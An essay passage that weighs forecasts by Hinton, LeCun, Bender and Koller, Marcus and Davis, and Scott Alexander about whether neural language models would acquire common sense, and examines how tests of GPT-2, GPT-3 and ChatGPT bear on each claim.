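The forecast about unsupervised learning also came true, because language models do most of their learning from unlabelled text. The last forecast, that reasoning with vectors would need new paradigms, is too vague to check, but it is more cautious than the interview. The newspaper reported that Google was on the brink of developing machines capable of logic and conversation, when Hinton had just co-written that new paradigms were still needed. Hinton may have been more excited in conversation than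 in print, or the excitement may have been the reporter's.

### A set of vectors instead of one

Researchers were already giving up on the single thought vector when Hinton made it famous. Cho, who worked on neural translation, called it "quite an unrealistic model" in his lecture slides and quoted a profane remark by the computer scientist Ray Mooney that you can't cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector. Cho, van Merrienboer and colleagues (2014) plotted translation quality for sentences of up to about 60 words and found that a newer method handled long sentences better than the single-vector encoder.

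In the newer method, called attention, the encoder keeps a separate vector for each word of the English sentence. Before producing each French word, the decoder compares its current state with all of these vectors, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. It can therefore use the relevant English words each time instead of relying on one summary of the sentence.

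In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout and is now used in nearly all language models. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) explains that transformers differ from earlier networks by working on sets of vectors instead of single ones. Every word in a passage has its own vector, and each layer updates that vector by drawing on the others. In one Winograd schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it is too large". To update the vector for "it", the network might give a weight of 0.7 to "trophy", 0.2 to "suitcase" and 0.1 to everything else (invented weights). The new vector then mostly carries information about the trophy.

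Hinton was right about the general mechanism but wrong about the specific one. As he expected, later systems represent meaning as vectors, learn those vectors from data and contain no hand-written rules of inference. He also expected them to encode each sentence as one vector and then reason over a sequence of sentences, which they do not do. When a language model works through a problem in steps, it usually writes the steps out as text, which seems at odds with Hinton's claim on a slide that "sentences are not even the shadows of thoughts". But the network still uses vectors to compute each word.

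The Nature review was more accurate on this point than the interview. Its forecast about selective attention proved correct, and Hinton had co-written the review before he gave the newspaper a simpler account. The transformer also came out of research on translation, which supports his choice of translation as the place to start.

Hinton also predicted the size of neural networks well. In a late 2016 interview with Robinson, *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that networks with more than about a billion weights, or parameters, were hard to train, and that a trillion would be possible in five years. Steady exponential growth between those two points would reach GPT-3's size in mid-2020, when OpenAI published it.

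Hinton's dated forecast should be judged by whether the result arrived by the deadline, even though he was partly wrong about the mechanism. His reasons matter more for deciding how far to trust his next forecast. If someone had produced common sense by extending Cyc, Hinton would have had the right date by luck, and nobody should have trusted him more afterwards. What happened reflects much better on his reasoning, because the single vector was a detail that others could replace while keeping the rest of his argument.

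Understanding a method well doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of when it will succeed. In 2016 Hinton predicted that within five years radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans, would no longer be needed. In late 2024, in Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, he admitted that this was wrong by a factor of two or perhaps three. He added that he had meant only reading scans, and thought he had said "five years, maybe ten". This forecast rested on the same confidence in learning from data as his forecast about common sense, so both are relevant to judging his record.

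### What would count as success by May 2025

*Connectionist AI*, an unsigned text that may be one of Hinton's answers from the Reddit session, contains a request to critics of neural networks. *Connectionist AI* says they should state in a clearly decidable way what the networks will never learn to do, because otherwise they can dismiss every advance with a new reason why it doesn't count. That is a reasonable demand to make of sceptics, and it applies equally to Hinton's own forecast, which came without any resolution criterion. Splitting it into parts makes it easier to supply one for each:

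| Part of the forecast | Whose wording | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Hinton's claim, reporter's date | A system answers new everyday questions about objects, people and events about as reliably as an ordinary adult |
| Logic | Reporter's | It reaches correct conclusions in several steps, on problems that most adults can solve |
| Natural conversation | Reporter's | Ordinary users can talk with it over many turns without it losing the thread |
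| Flirtation | Hinton on how hard, reporter on how soon | It writes messages that most readers recognise as flirting and that suit the situation |
| Attachment | Hinton's claim, reporter's timing | Studies find a sizeable number of users who feel attached to it |
| Irony | Hinton's | Systems master literal meaning well before they reliably recognise irony |

The first criterion does not specify how to judge a system that beats most adults on average but occasionally makes mistakes no adult would make. Anyone who thinks common sense rules out such mistakes will want a stricter test, but the phrase "something approaching" favours a more lenient one.

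The forecast for logic and conversation has two possible deadlines. "On the brink" suggests a year or two, but both abilities were also part of the forecast of machines with common sense, which had a ten-year deadline. The forecast about conversation failed on the shorter deadline, because in about 2017 Hinton was still listing assistants that "know how to hold a conversation" among the things coming soon. ChatGPT, the obvious candidate for meeting the criterion, came out seven and a half years after the interview, too late for the shorter deadline but well within the longer one.

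Hinton thought a flirtatious program would "probably be quite simple" to make, though not a subtle one. Early tests of Google's Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers to emails, may support him. According to an article quoted by the Lowy Institute, it often proposed inappropriate romantic replies. The criterion in the table therefore requires messages that suit the situation.

Attachment is different because it depends on the users as much as on the machine. "I don't see why you shouldn't grow quite attached to them", Hinton said, and people may well grow attached to a program that has no common sense at all. The newspaper also placed friendship "not long afterwards", so this part wasn't strictly due by May 2025. If people grew attached to machines before then, Hinton's forecast would have succeeded, but that wouldn't be evidence that the machines had common sense.

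Hinton's remark on irony was partly a joke, since he added that computers would reach the level of Americans before that of the British. The serious part was his forecast that a machine has to be "master of the literal first" before it can understand irony. He set no deadline, so a system that understood irony early would refute the forecast only if it still struggled with plain statements.

### Hinton's later assessment

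In October 2020, a little over halfway through the decade, an interviewer asked Hinton whether common sense was the next big capability to tackle. MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020) quotes him as agreeing that it was "one of the very important things", so he evidently didn't think machines had it yet. He said deep learning would be able to do everything, but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" of the kind that had produced the transformer, and a massive increase in scale. He thought GPT-3 must understand a lot to write as it did, but it wasn't clear how much. He was more impressed by a robot that could take a block out of a drawer and say that it had done so.

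The following year, six years into his ten-year forecast, Hinton was still describing both common sense and logic as unfinished work. In *Deep Learning for AI*, he and his co-authors wrote that people and animals learn the background knowledge behind common sense largely by observation, and that how they do so is a key question for the future of AI. They described deep learning for tasks that require deliberate, step-by-step reasoning as "still in its infancy".

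ChatGPT changed how Hinton talked about machine understanding. In January 2023 he gave an example on the radio programme On the Media, in *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. Asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, ChatGPT wrote that all socks are endowed with certain inalienable rights by their manufacturer. Hinton said the program had worked out that a manufacturer is to socks what God is to people. He called this understanding by analogy and said it was much more like human understanding than symbolic AI was.

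The example fits the Nature review's account of common sense, but it is a single good answer that Hinton chose, and it doesn't show how often the program got such things wrong. He conceded that chatbots were weaker at explicit reasoning, but added that people are bad at it too. He also said he hesitated to predict more than about five years ahead, which is half the span of his 2015 forecast.

In the late 2024 interview with Valence, Hinton said that even enthusiasts for neural networks in 2010 would not have believed that something like GPT-4 would exist 14 years later. He described it as "not a very good expert, but an expert at everything", able to give a decent answer on British tax law or on solving equations. He agreed with the interviewer that progress had been faster than he anticipated. His main explanation was that nobody had understood how many connections and how much data and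 computing power the method needed.

The extent of GPT-4's knowledge therefore surprised him more than its fluent English. This doesn't contradict the 2015 forecast, partly because he was comparing GPT-4 with expectations from 2010. The definition of common sense also leaves out book learning such as tax law, so someone could expect machines to have an ordinary person's grasp of the world by 2025 and still be astonished if one acquired knowledge of tax law before it had that grasp.

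Hinton had been too cautious about humour. In the late 2016 interview he told Robinson that it might be "a very long time" before computers understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people do. The title of Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* suggests how far his view later moved. By then he complained that AI was still terrible at telling jokes, especially at landing the punchline, but he expected that to change too, saying, "Being a comedian is not a job for the future."

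## The claim by LeCun, and by Bender and Koller, that text is not enough

Yann LeCun agreed with Hinton that machines would get common sense by learning from data, but he doubted that text was the right data. In his view, written language leaves out most of what babies learn about objects before they can talk, so no model trained only on text, however large, could acquire that knowledge. The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had reached a similar conclusion in 2020 by asking what meaning is. Both are claims that something is impossible, and most of the argument since has been about what would refute them.

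### The object on the table

LeCun gave his best-known example in January 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, in his second interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If he puts an object on a table and pushes the table, everyone knows that the object will move with it. According to the machine-made transcript, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he said that there is "no text in the world, I believe, that explains this". A machine trained on text, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", was therefore "never gonna learn about this". OpenAI's newest numbered model was then GPT-3, so "GPT 5000" was a joking way of saying that no amount of scaling would help.

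The argument's premises are that nobody has written the fact down and that a model trained on text learns only what someone has written down. If both are true, a bigger model fails just as a smaller one does, because the fact is missing from all of its training text. LeCun thought Cyc was hopeless for much the same reason.

He defended the first premise in another interview with Fridman in March 2024. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records him arguing that people don't need to tell each other what they all already know. Fridman objected that such knowledge is still implied in text. If he knocked over a cup, LeCun might make fun of him, and the joke would reveal something about gravity and about what breaks. A reader could work out the physics from enough jokes like that, though inefficiently. LeCun granted that a model could probably learn from text that people can't get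 from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers. But he thought most of what people learn as babies is not in text in any form.

The first premise may well be true if it means that no author had ever explained the point about the table, but it is much less plausible if it also rules out indirect evidence, such as stories in which someone bumps a table and spills the coffee.

GPT-3, which already existed, and later systems put the second premise in doubt. GPT-3 had learned from text alone, without extra training on example answers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave it some worked examples followed by a new sum. It got every two-digit addition right and about 80 percent of the three-digit ones. They searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 could usually answer a sum that it had probably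 never seen. That refutes the premise as a general rule, but it doesn't prove that a model can work out every unwritten fact about tables. Text contains many sums to generalise from, but perhaps fewer useful clues about friction.

### Asking ChatGPT about a sheet of paper

A documented retest used a question similar to the table question. Around 2023, LeCun had Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts the Big Technology Podcast, ask ChatGPT what happens if you hold a sheet of paper horizontally in both hands and let go with the left. ChatGPT replied that the paper would float towards the left hand. Kantrowitz read the answer aloud and believed it until LeCun pointed out that it was nonsense.

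Kantrowitz asked again in March 2025. This time ChatGPT correctly answered that the left side would drop while the right hand held up the other side, so the paper would pivot around the right hand. He did not name the model version on either occasion. One answer each time is also weak evidence, because chatbots generate text partly at random and may answer the same question differently if asked again.

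LeCun was unimpressed and said that someone working for OpenAI might have been given this question and supplied the answer for further training. He had no evidence of this, but the suspicion was reasonable because the question came from a popular podcast. The table example has the same problem, because transcripts of LeCun's interview have stated since January 2022 that the object moves with the table. His first premise is therefore no longer true.

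Recent models are also difficult to use as a test because many of them learn from images as well as text. If such a model knows what happens to an object on a moving table, it may have learned this from pictures, which would fit LeCun's view. A clean retest would need a model that had read only text written before the interview and had received no example answers from people. It would also need new questions of the same kind that specify how hard the push is. If someone suddenly shoves a table, a tall vase on it may slide or fall over, so a model that mentioned this would give a better answer than LeCun's.

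LeCun's reply also changed his claim. In 2022 he said that a model could never learn the fact from text. If OpenAI's staff typed in the right answer and the model learned it, the model did learn the fact from text. In 2025 he argued that nobody could do this for every question, because there are infinitely many and people keep asking unusual ones. That position is easier to defend, but it leads to a different prediction, that models will do well on familiar questions and badly on new ones. Checking that prediction requires broad tests with fresh questions rather than a single famous example.

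Kantrowitz had also tried OpenAI's video generator, Sora. It made a convincing clip of a man on a chair kicking his legs, which bent at the joints and stayed attached. But when he asked for a car driving into a haystack, the car stood still and a haystack grew out of its bonnet. LeCun said the developers had trained the system on plenty of videos of people because users ask for them. So by his account, learning from video isn't enough either if the system learns in the wrong way.

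### A child's eyes and a cat's brain

LeCun's more general argument compares how much data a child and a language model take in. He made the calculation in both 2024 and 2025, with different numbers:

| | March 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to train a large model | 10¹³ tokens | 3 × 10¹³ tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
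| Data from the eyes per second | 20 megabytes | 2 megabytes |
| Total through the eyes | about 10¹⁵ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |

A token is a word or a piece of one. In LeCun's first version, the child had received about fifty times as much data as the model. In the second, the amounts were roughly equal, partly because models were being trained on more text, but mainly because he had cut his estimate of the data received through the eyes by 90%. Both times he concluded that text is too poor a source to produce human-level intelligence, but the first figures support this much better than the second.

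Counting bytes may be the wrong comparison. As Fridman pointed out in 2024, language is highly compressed, so a sentence can carry more useful information than a much larger piece of video. Most of what a child sees is repetitive, such as the same bedroom wall for hours. Children born blind also develop common sense, although LeCun could reply that touch supplies a similar amount of data. How the child uses the data may matter more than how much there is. Fridman suggested in 2022 that evolution had given cats a head start on physics, and LeCun answered that cats learn it as we do. If Fridman is even partly right, the calculation leaves out whatever evolution has built into a newborn.

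LeCun often uses cats in his arguments. According to Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he told the Observer in February 2024 that a house cat's brain has about 800 million neurons. At 2,000 connections per neuron, that is 1.6 trillion connections, and he treated each one as equivalent to a parameter in a model. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.76 trillion parameters, so by this measure it was already the size of a cat's brain. LeCun asked why it wasn't as smart as a cat, which can remember, understand its physical surroundings and plan complicated actions.

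The comparison is a reasonable objection to the idea that size alone is enough. The equivalence is very rough, however, and LeCun himself had used 1,000 connections per neuron two years earlier. The comparison is also hard to turn into a forecast that anyone could score, because a cat can't answer the question about the table and a chatbot has no body to jump onto one. A fair contest would need a robot, and the result would depend on its sensors and motors as well as on the model controlling it.

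### World models and planning

The table example and the cat are both illustrations of a larger thesis. LeCun thinks that intelligence depends on a world model, an internal representation of how things behave that can be used to predict what happens next. He usually describes one that takes actions into account:

next state = f(present state, action)

A system with such a model can plan by predicting where several possible sequences of actions would lead and picking one that ends close to its goal. LeCun's example from 2022 is a driver on a cliff road who knows, without trying it, that turning the wheel towards the edge would send the car over. A system that learned only by trial and error would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to learn this.

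In 2022 LeCun called training by prediction the "best shot" at intelligence that anyone had proposed, although he wasn't sure whether it would lead to the level of a human or only of a cat. His objection concerns what the system predicts. A language model can give a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens that might come next. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable anyway. If you knock over a cup of water next to your phone, for example, you can predict that the phone will get wet but not what shape the puddle will be.

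LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It works roughly like this for video:

1. The system takes a clip and a copy of it with a large part hidden.
2. An encoder turns each of them into a vector.
3. A second network tries to predict the vector for the full clip from the one for the damaged copy.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error, so the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict and keep those that help.

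An encoder that produced the same vector for every clip would make prediction trivial, so the training method has to prevent this. LeCun told the Big Technology Podcast that Meta had shown a system trained this way clips of impossible events. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen comes down the ball is gone. The system's prediction error rose sharply, which he took as an early hint of common sense. This is evidence that a machine can learn some physics by watching, which supports half of his thesis, but the experiment didn't test whether another machine could learn the same physics by reading.

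The other half of the thesis, that language models will hit a limit, has a more mixed record. In 2024 LeCun argued that their errors build up. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1 percent, that chance is 37 percent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. He called independence "a very strong assumption", and it must be badly wrong, because GPT-4 was already writing coherent answers of 1,000 tokens. One odd word rarely ruins an answer, and a model can sometimes correct itself later.

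LeCun also said in 2024 that many systems would plan their answers within a few years, but that their design would be extremely different from existing language models. Companies soon released models that work through problems before answering. Most still produce their reasoning one token at a time, so he was right that the ability would come but largely wrong about the design. A year later, he called the results limited and said the models were not really reasoning.

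By 2026 LeCun had left Meta and become executive chairman of AMI Labs, named after "advanced machine intelligence", his term for the kind of intelligence people and animals have. He therefore has a commercial interest in the limits of language models, though he was describing those limits long before then. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he told James Manyika, a Google executive, that current systems don't come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning. He has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but he thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs. He admitted he was surprised that something as simple as predicting the next word works so well.

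LeCun doesn't mention the table in that conversation, but he keeps the argument about unusual questions, that a system that seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid" because nobody trained it for a particular version of a question. He also distinguishes a pure language model from a system that generates many answers and has a second network choose the best, which he regards as a primitive form of search. This technical distinction is fair, but it means that a success by one of the newer systems wouldn't count against his claim about pure language models, and fewer and fewer of the leading systems are pure in his sense.

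The larger thesis could be right even if the example was wrong. A system might answer any question about pushing a table and still be unable to clear the table after dinner, a task LeCun says a ten-year-old can learn in one go. In March 2025 he also said there was "absolutely no way" that scaling language models would produce human-level AI within two years, that is, by March 2027. He thought the new kind of system might become practical in three to five years, between 2028 and 2030.

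### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), made a broader claim than LeCun's. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to achieve with it. Understanding a sentence means getting from its form to that intention. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because its data contains only one side of the relation.

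They illustrate it with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

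At first A notices nothing, since most of their messages are small talk. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it turned out. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but it may still fool A with general praise of the kind B used to send. Later a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks urgently how to make a weapon from them. To help, the octopus has to connect the words with actual sticks and an actual bear. Bender and Koller say it would fail the Turing test at this point.

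The story is most convincing about reference, since nothing on the cable could show the octopus what a coconut looks like. But useful advice about sticks and bears depends mainly on how things relate to each other, such as that a long stick keeps an animal further away than a short one, and text is full of such relations. Language models are also trained on survival guides, not just on chat between two people like the octopus overheard. Bender and Koller anticipated the reply that there might be enough text, and rejected it on the grounds that more text still provides only form.

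### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 did

To see how a real model would respond, Bender and Koller typed A's plea into a public demonstration of GPT-2. It continued with "You're not going to get away with this!" They also tried a longer prompt that made the task clearer, but the continuations, which are given in an appendix, would not have helped someone facing a bear either.

In a second appendix, Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on arithmetic, which they treated as another world outside language. They had the model complete "Three plus five equals" five times. They concluded from the results that the problem was beyond GPT-2, and argued that it was beyond any pure language model.

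That last clause was a testable claim of impossibility, and it had failed before Bender and Koller presented the paper in July 2020. Brown and colleagues had published GPT-3's perfect score on two-digit addition at the end of May. GPT-3 is the right model for the test because it was trained on neither pictures nor people's ratings of its answers. Its questions were worded differently from Bender and Koller's example and came with worked examples, but those were also text. A defender of the thesis could say that arithmetic is a special case, because the rules for adding numerals are themselves patterns in form. That is a good point, although Bender and Koller chose the example themselves.

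The bear is a poorer test for today's chatbots. Suppose one of them tells A to stop running, face the bear and back away slowly. Its developers have trained it on people's ratings, which reward answers that give users what they wanted. Bender and Koller had already allowed that a system might learn meaning from data that included more than form, to the extent that the data represented speakers' intentions. Ratings arguably represent those intentions, and pictures represent part of the outside world. Sensible advice from such a chatbot therefore wouldn't count against their thesis, even though the octopus couldn't give that kind of answer.

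Bender and Koller similarly argued that a model trained on all the Java code from a public website, and nothing else, could not be expected to run a program and report the output. Later language models can often give the output of a short program. But public code is full of comments and tests that state what the result should be, so these models were trained on much more than bare code.

### Whether the thesis predicts behaviour

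If meaning is by definition a link to things outside language, and the octopus has no such link, then it lacks meaning however well it writes, and nothing it says could be evidence otherwise. On this reading, the thesis isn't a forecast, and the sums and the bear are irrelevant to it.

Bender and Koller compared their story with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book and produces perfect Chinese replies. Searle accepted that the behaviour could be flawless but denied that it would amount to understanding. Bender and Koller, however, were predicting behaviour. They argued that, whatever passing a Turing test would prove, a system trained only on form would fail a "sufficiently sensitive" one, because it can't connect what it says to the world.

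Bender and Koller gave no criterion for settling their claim. The phrase "sufficiently sensitive" sets no limit on how demanding the test may become, so each time a model passes one, a critic can ask for another. The closest they came to a fixed test was the prompt "Three plus five equals".

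## The claim by Marcus and Davis that scale would not cure such errors

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis also expected language models to keep failing at common sense, but they didn't blame the training data. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thought text was enough for a reader with the right mental equipment. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which he wrote in January 2020, he called it "absurd" to excuse a model because it had never seen pictures. People understand a six-word story about unworn baby shoes for sale without any. (Those readers have met babies and shoes, so the example proves less than he suggests.)

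Marcus and his co-author Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argue that language models lack a robust world model. A person who reads that two trophies are on a table and that a friend then adds another keeps a record of the scene and updates the count from two to three. In Marcus's view, a language model only predicts that a number should come next and picks one that tends to follow such words. A bigger model will pick better because it has learned from more text, but it still won't keep a record of the trophies. If he is right, scaling will remove particular mistakes, but others of the same kind will keep appearing.

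Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told The New Yorker that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that "prediction does not equal understanding". The main question is whether a network can learn to keep such a record just by being trained to predict. Keeping track of the trophies helps with predicting the next word, so training ought to favour parameters that do it. Marcus doubted that this would ever work reliably. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) instead proposed a hybrid centred on cognitive models that would combine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning.

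### Trophies, cookies and GPT-2

Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment on how much a machine can learn from data alone. OpenAI had trained the network on 40 gigabytes of text without building in any grammar or any facts about space, time or objects. Marcus praised its fluency and its ability to stick to a topic. When a passage said that the speaker grew up in Athens and stopped after the word "fluent", GPT-2 supplied "Greek".

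GPT-2 did much worse when it had to follow events. It gave five as the total of two trophies plus another, and 24 as the number of cookies on four plates that held one each. Marcus also tried five smaller places in the sentence about which language a person speaks fluently. GPT-2 gave a sensible answer only for the Spanish city of Figueres, and for Mykonos it gave Creole. When he entered the same passage about a man from Delphi three times, it gave Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. On a pilot benchmark he had presented the month before, GPT-2 scored about 20.6 percent.

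Marcus concluded that learning from data alone had "so far" failed. He also cited Hinton's 2015 forecast and wrote that, five years after thought vectors became popular, reasoning was still unsolved. This was a fair description of GPT-2 but weak evidence about larger models, because tests of one model at one size can't show whether errors become less common as models grow.

LeCun had dismissed the trophy problem as peculiar to numbers, which GPT-2 had not been specifically trained to handle. More than three years later, Marcus complained in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that LeCun was now making the points he had once rejected, without crediting Marcus.

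GPT-3 did better on the same kind of prompt within months. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried Marcus's questions again inside a story in which Stephen Hawking answers clearly and correctly, and reported that GPT-3 had so far handled all of them well.

### The GPT-3 tests of August 2020

OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. Marcus and Davis published all 157 tests, which covered about 80 distinct prompts, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). Summers-Stay ran most prompts at a temperature of 0, where GPT-3 always outputs the most probable next token, and again at 0.7, where its choice is partly random.

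Marcus and Davis judged 71 GPT-3 continuations to be successes, 70 to be failures and 16 to be flawed. They presented six of the failures to a wider audience in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review.

In one prompt, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay. You try to sniff it, but you have a bad cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis thought it had picked up a phrase that often follows such words, without working out whether the mixture was dangerous. The full list of prompts partly supports them. When the added liquid was bleach, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital, so its answers for a poison and a harmless drink were similar. But the grape juice prompt also reads like the start of a poisoning story, and a human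 writer might well have continued it the same way.

In the other example, you want to serve dinner to a small party in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 had to complete a sentence about what you will have to do to get the table in. It wrote that you will have to remove the door, and then that you use a table saw to cut the door in half and remove the top half. Marcus and Davis pointed out that people normally tip the table on its side or take off its legs. The bottom half of the door would still be in the way, and a table saw is no use on a hanging door because the saw is built into a workbench.

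That answer came from the setting with a temperature of 0. At the other setting, GPT-3's answer was that you would have to take the table apart. Marcus and Davis marked this as a success, but the magazine article included only the failure. The same happened with a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. One setting produced a sensible story about a cigarette butt stuck in the glass, but the article included only the other result, in which a man responds by founding the Cremation Association of North America.

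### How the prompts were chosen and sampled

Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be difficult. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game answered reasonably. They didn't record how many they dropped, and critics pointed out that there could have been a hundred unrecorded successes for each recorded failure. If the game and GPT-3 had behaved identically, GPT-3 would have failed every remaining test, so its 71 successes partly measure how much the two programs differed. Marcus and Davis said that their totals were "essentially meaningless" and warned other researchers not to use the list as a benchmark.

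The list therefore proves that GPT-3 made some mistakes that hardly any adult would make. It can't show how often GPT-3 made them.

In a discussion titled *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3*, one commenter made a second criticism, arguing that a temperature of 0 can hide an answer the model would usually give. Suppose a model assigns a 40 percent chance to one wrong answer and 12 percent to each of five correct answers that differ only in wording. At a temperature of 0, it gives the wrong answer every time, but sampling by those probabilities would make it right 60 percent of the time. (The numbers are invented, and a real model chooses one token at a time.) One wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a model has no knowledge, although one right answer can show that it has some.

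Prompts matter for the same reason. Marcus and Davis themselves reported that GPT-3 correctly called the juice mixture safe when they introduced the story as a question about dangerous mixtures and offered two answers. They were unimpressed, because users can't know in advance which wording will work. That objection is good support for their claim that people can't rely on the program, but weaker support for their claim that it lacks the knowledge.

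Marcus and Davis sometimes marked GPT-3 harshly too. In one prompt, a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share his spoon, and they failed this answer because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the prompt was already unrealistic, and a program trained to continue text should arguably produce a continuation that suits the story it is given.

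### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In June 2022 The Economist published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, by the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter called the achievements of neural networks astonishing, but he and a colleague had also tested GPT-3 in a different way, by asking it questions with absurd premises. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, the answer was toast and fruit.

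These answers are stranger than a mistake about furniture, because GPT-3 gave no sign that anything was wrong with the questions. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, another LessWrong post, replied that GPT-3 imitates many kinds of speaker and will object to nonsense if prompted to, for example with the words "yo be real". So GPT-3 could often tell nonsense from sense, but did so only when prompted. A commenter there found the defence incomplete, because early chatbots still often made things up even after developers had trained them on human ratings, which should favour "I don't know" over inventing an answer.

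Retests of these questions have the same weakness as retests of LeCun's table, because Hofstadter's article has been on the web since 2022.

### Alexander's counter-forecast

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the opposite forecast in June 2022. In *My Bet*, he described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, someone (usually Marcus) shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says they require real intelligence, and a bigger model then does those tasks. Critics then find slightly harder tasks, and the cycle repeats.

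Alexander gave Marcus's old prompts to the newest version of GPT-3. It correctly answered between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he graded, and he scored it four and a half out of six on the failures in the magazine. He also tried similar questions of his own to check whether OpenAI had entered the answers by hand, and found no sign that it had.

Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran 80 examples and marked them strictly:

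| | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

GPT-3 had even become worse at some prompts. When asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, it gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020, but in 2022 its answer was five. Davis and Marcus agreed that bizarre answers had become much rarer and the remaining errors subtler, but their three marks don't show this progress.

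Their objection to Alexander's method is right, but their own numbers don't show that progress had stalled. With samples this small, chance could easily produce a gap of five percentage points in either direction, or hide a real gain of ten. They also did the marking themselves. Neither retest isolated the effect of model size, because OpenAI had given the newer version extra training to follow instructions.

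Alexander argued mainly that the results from GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave no grounds for concluding that a much larger model would fail. GPT-2 reasoned badly, and GPT-3, about a hundred times bigger, reasoned noticeably better. He estimated that the brain has 100 trillion parameters, which would make GPT-3 about a thousand times smaller, but called the estimate "irresponsible". He said he was close to 50-50 on whether world modelling emerges from pattern matching at sufficient scale.

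Alexander then asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had asked GPT. She scored 73 percent and GPT-3 scored 63 percent, a gap of one and a half answers if she answered all 15 of the prompts he had retested. Alexander argued that five-year-olds aren't missing a part of the brain that adults have, so a mediocre score can't show that a mechanism is absent. But one child is too small a sample to generalize from. Marcus could also reply that his argument is about how GPT-3 fails, and that the child failed in different ways. The two percentages don't show whether she did.

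Alexander gave probabilities for what would follow:

- By 2030, a language model based on deep learning would be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission (97 percent).
- By 2030, one would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old at it (66 percent).
- The first system most people call generally intelligent would descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 (90 percent).
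- It would do so without a paradigm shift towards symbolic components that people had deliberately added (66 percent).
- It would need no further paradigm shifts at all beyond basics such as sensors and more room for text (40 percent).

These claims are much easier to score than most in this dispute. The second comes closest to contradicting Marcus and Davis, and Alexander gave it a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

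### The bet on pictures

Alexander's bet was about images. DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that drew pictures from descriptions, often confused which object went where. Alexander expected developers to fix this soon. A reader called Vitor replied that the program made such errors because it lacked an internal world model, and that solving the problem properly would be as hard as solving AI itself.

They agreed on five descriptions, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A program would draw ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail for at least three descriptions.

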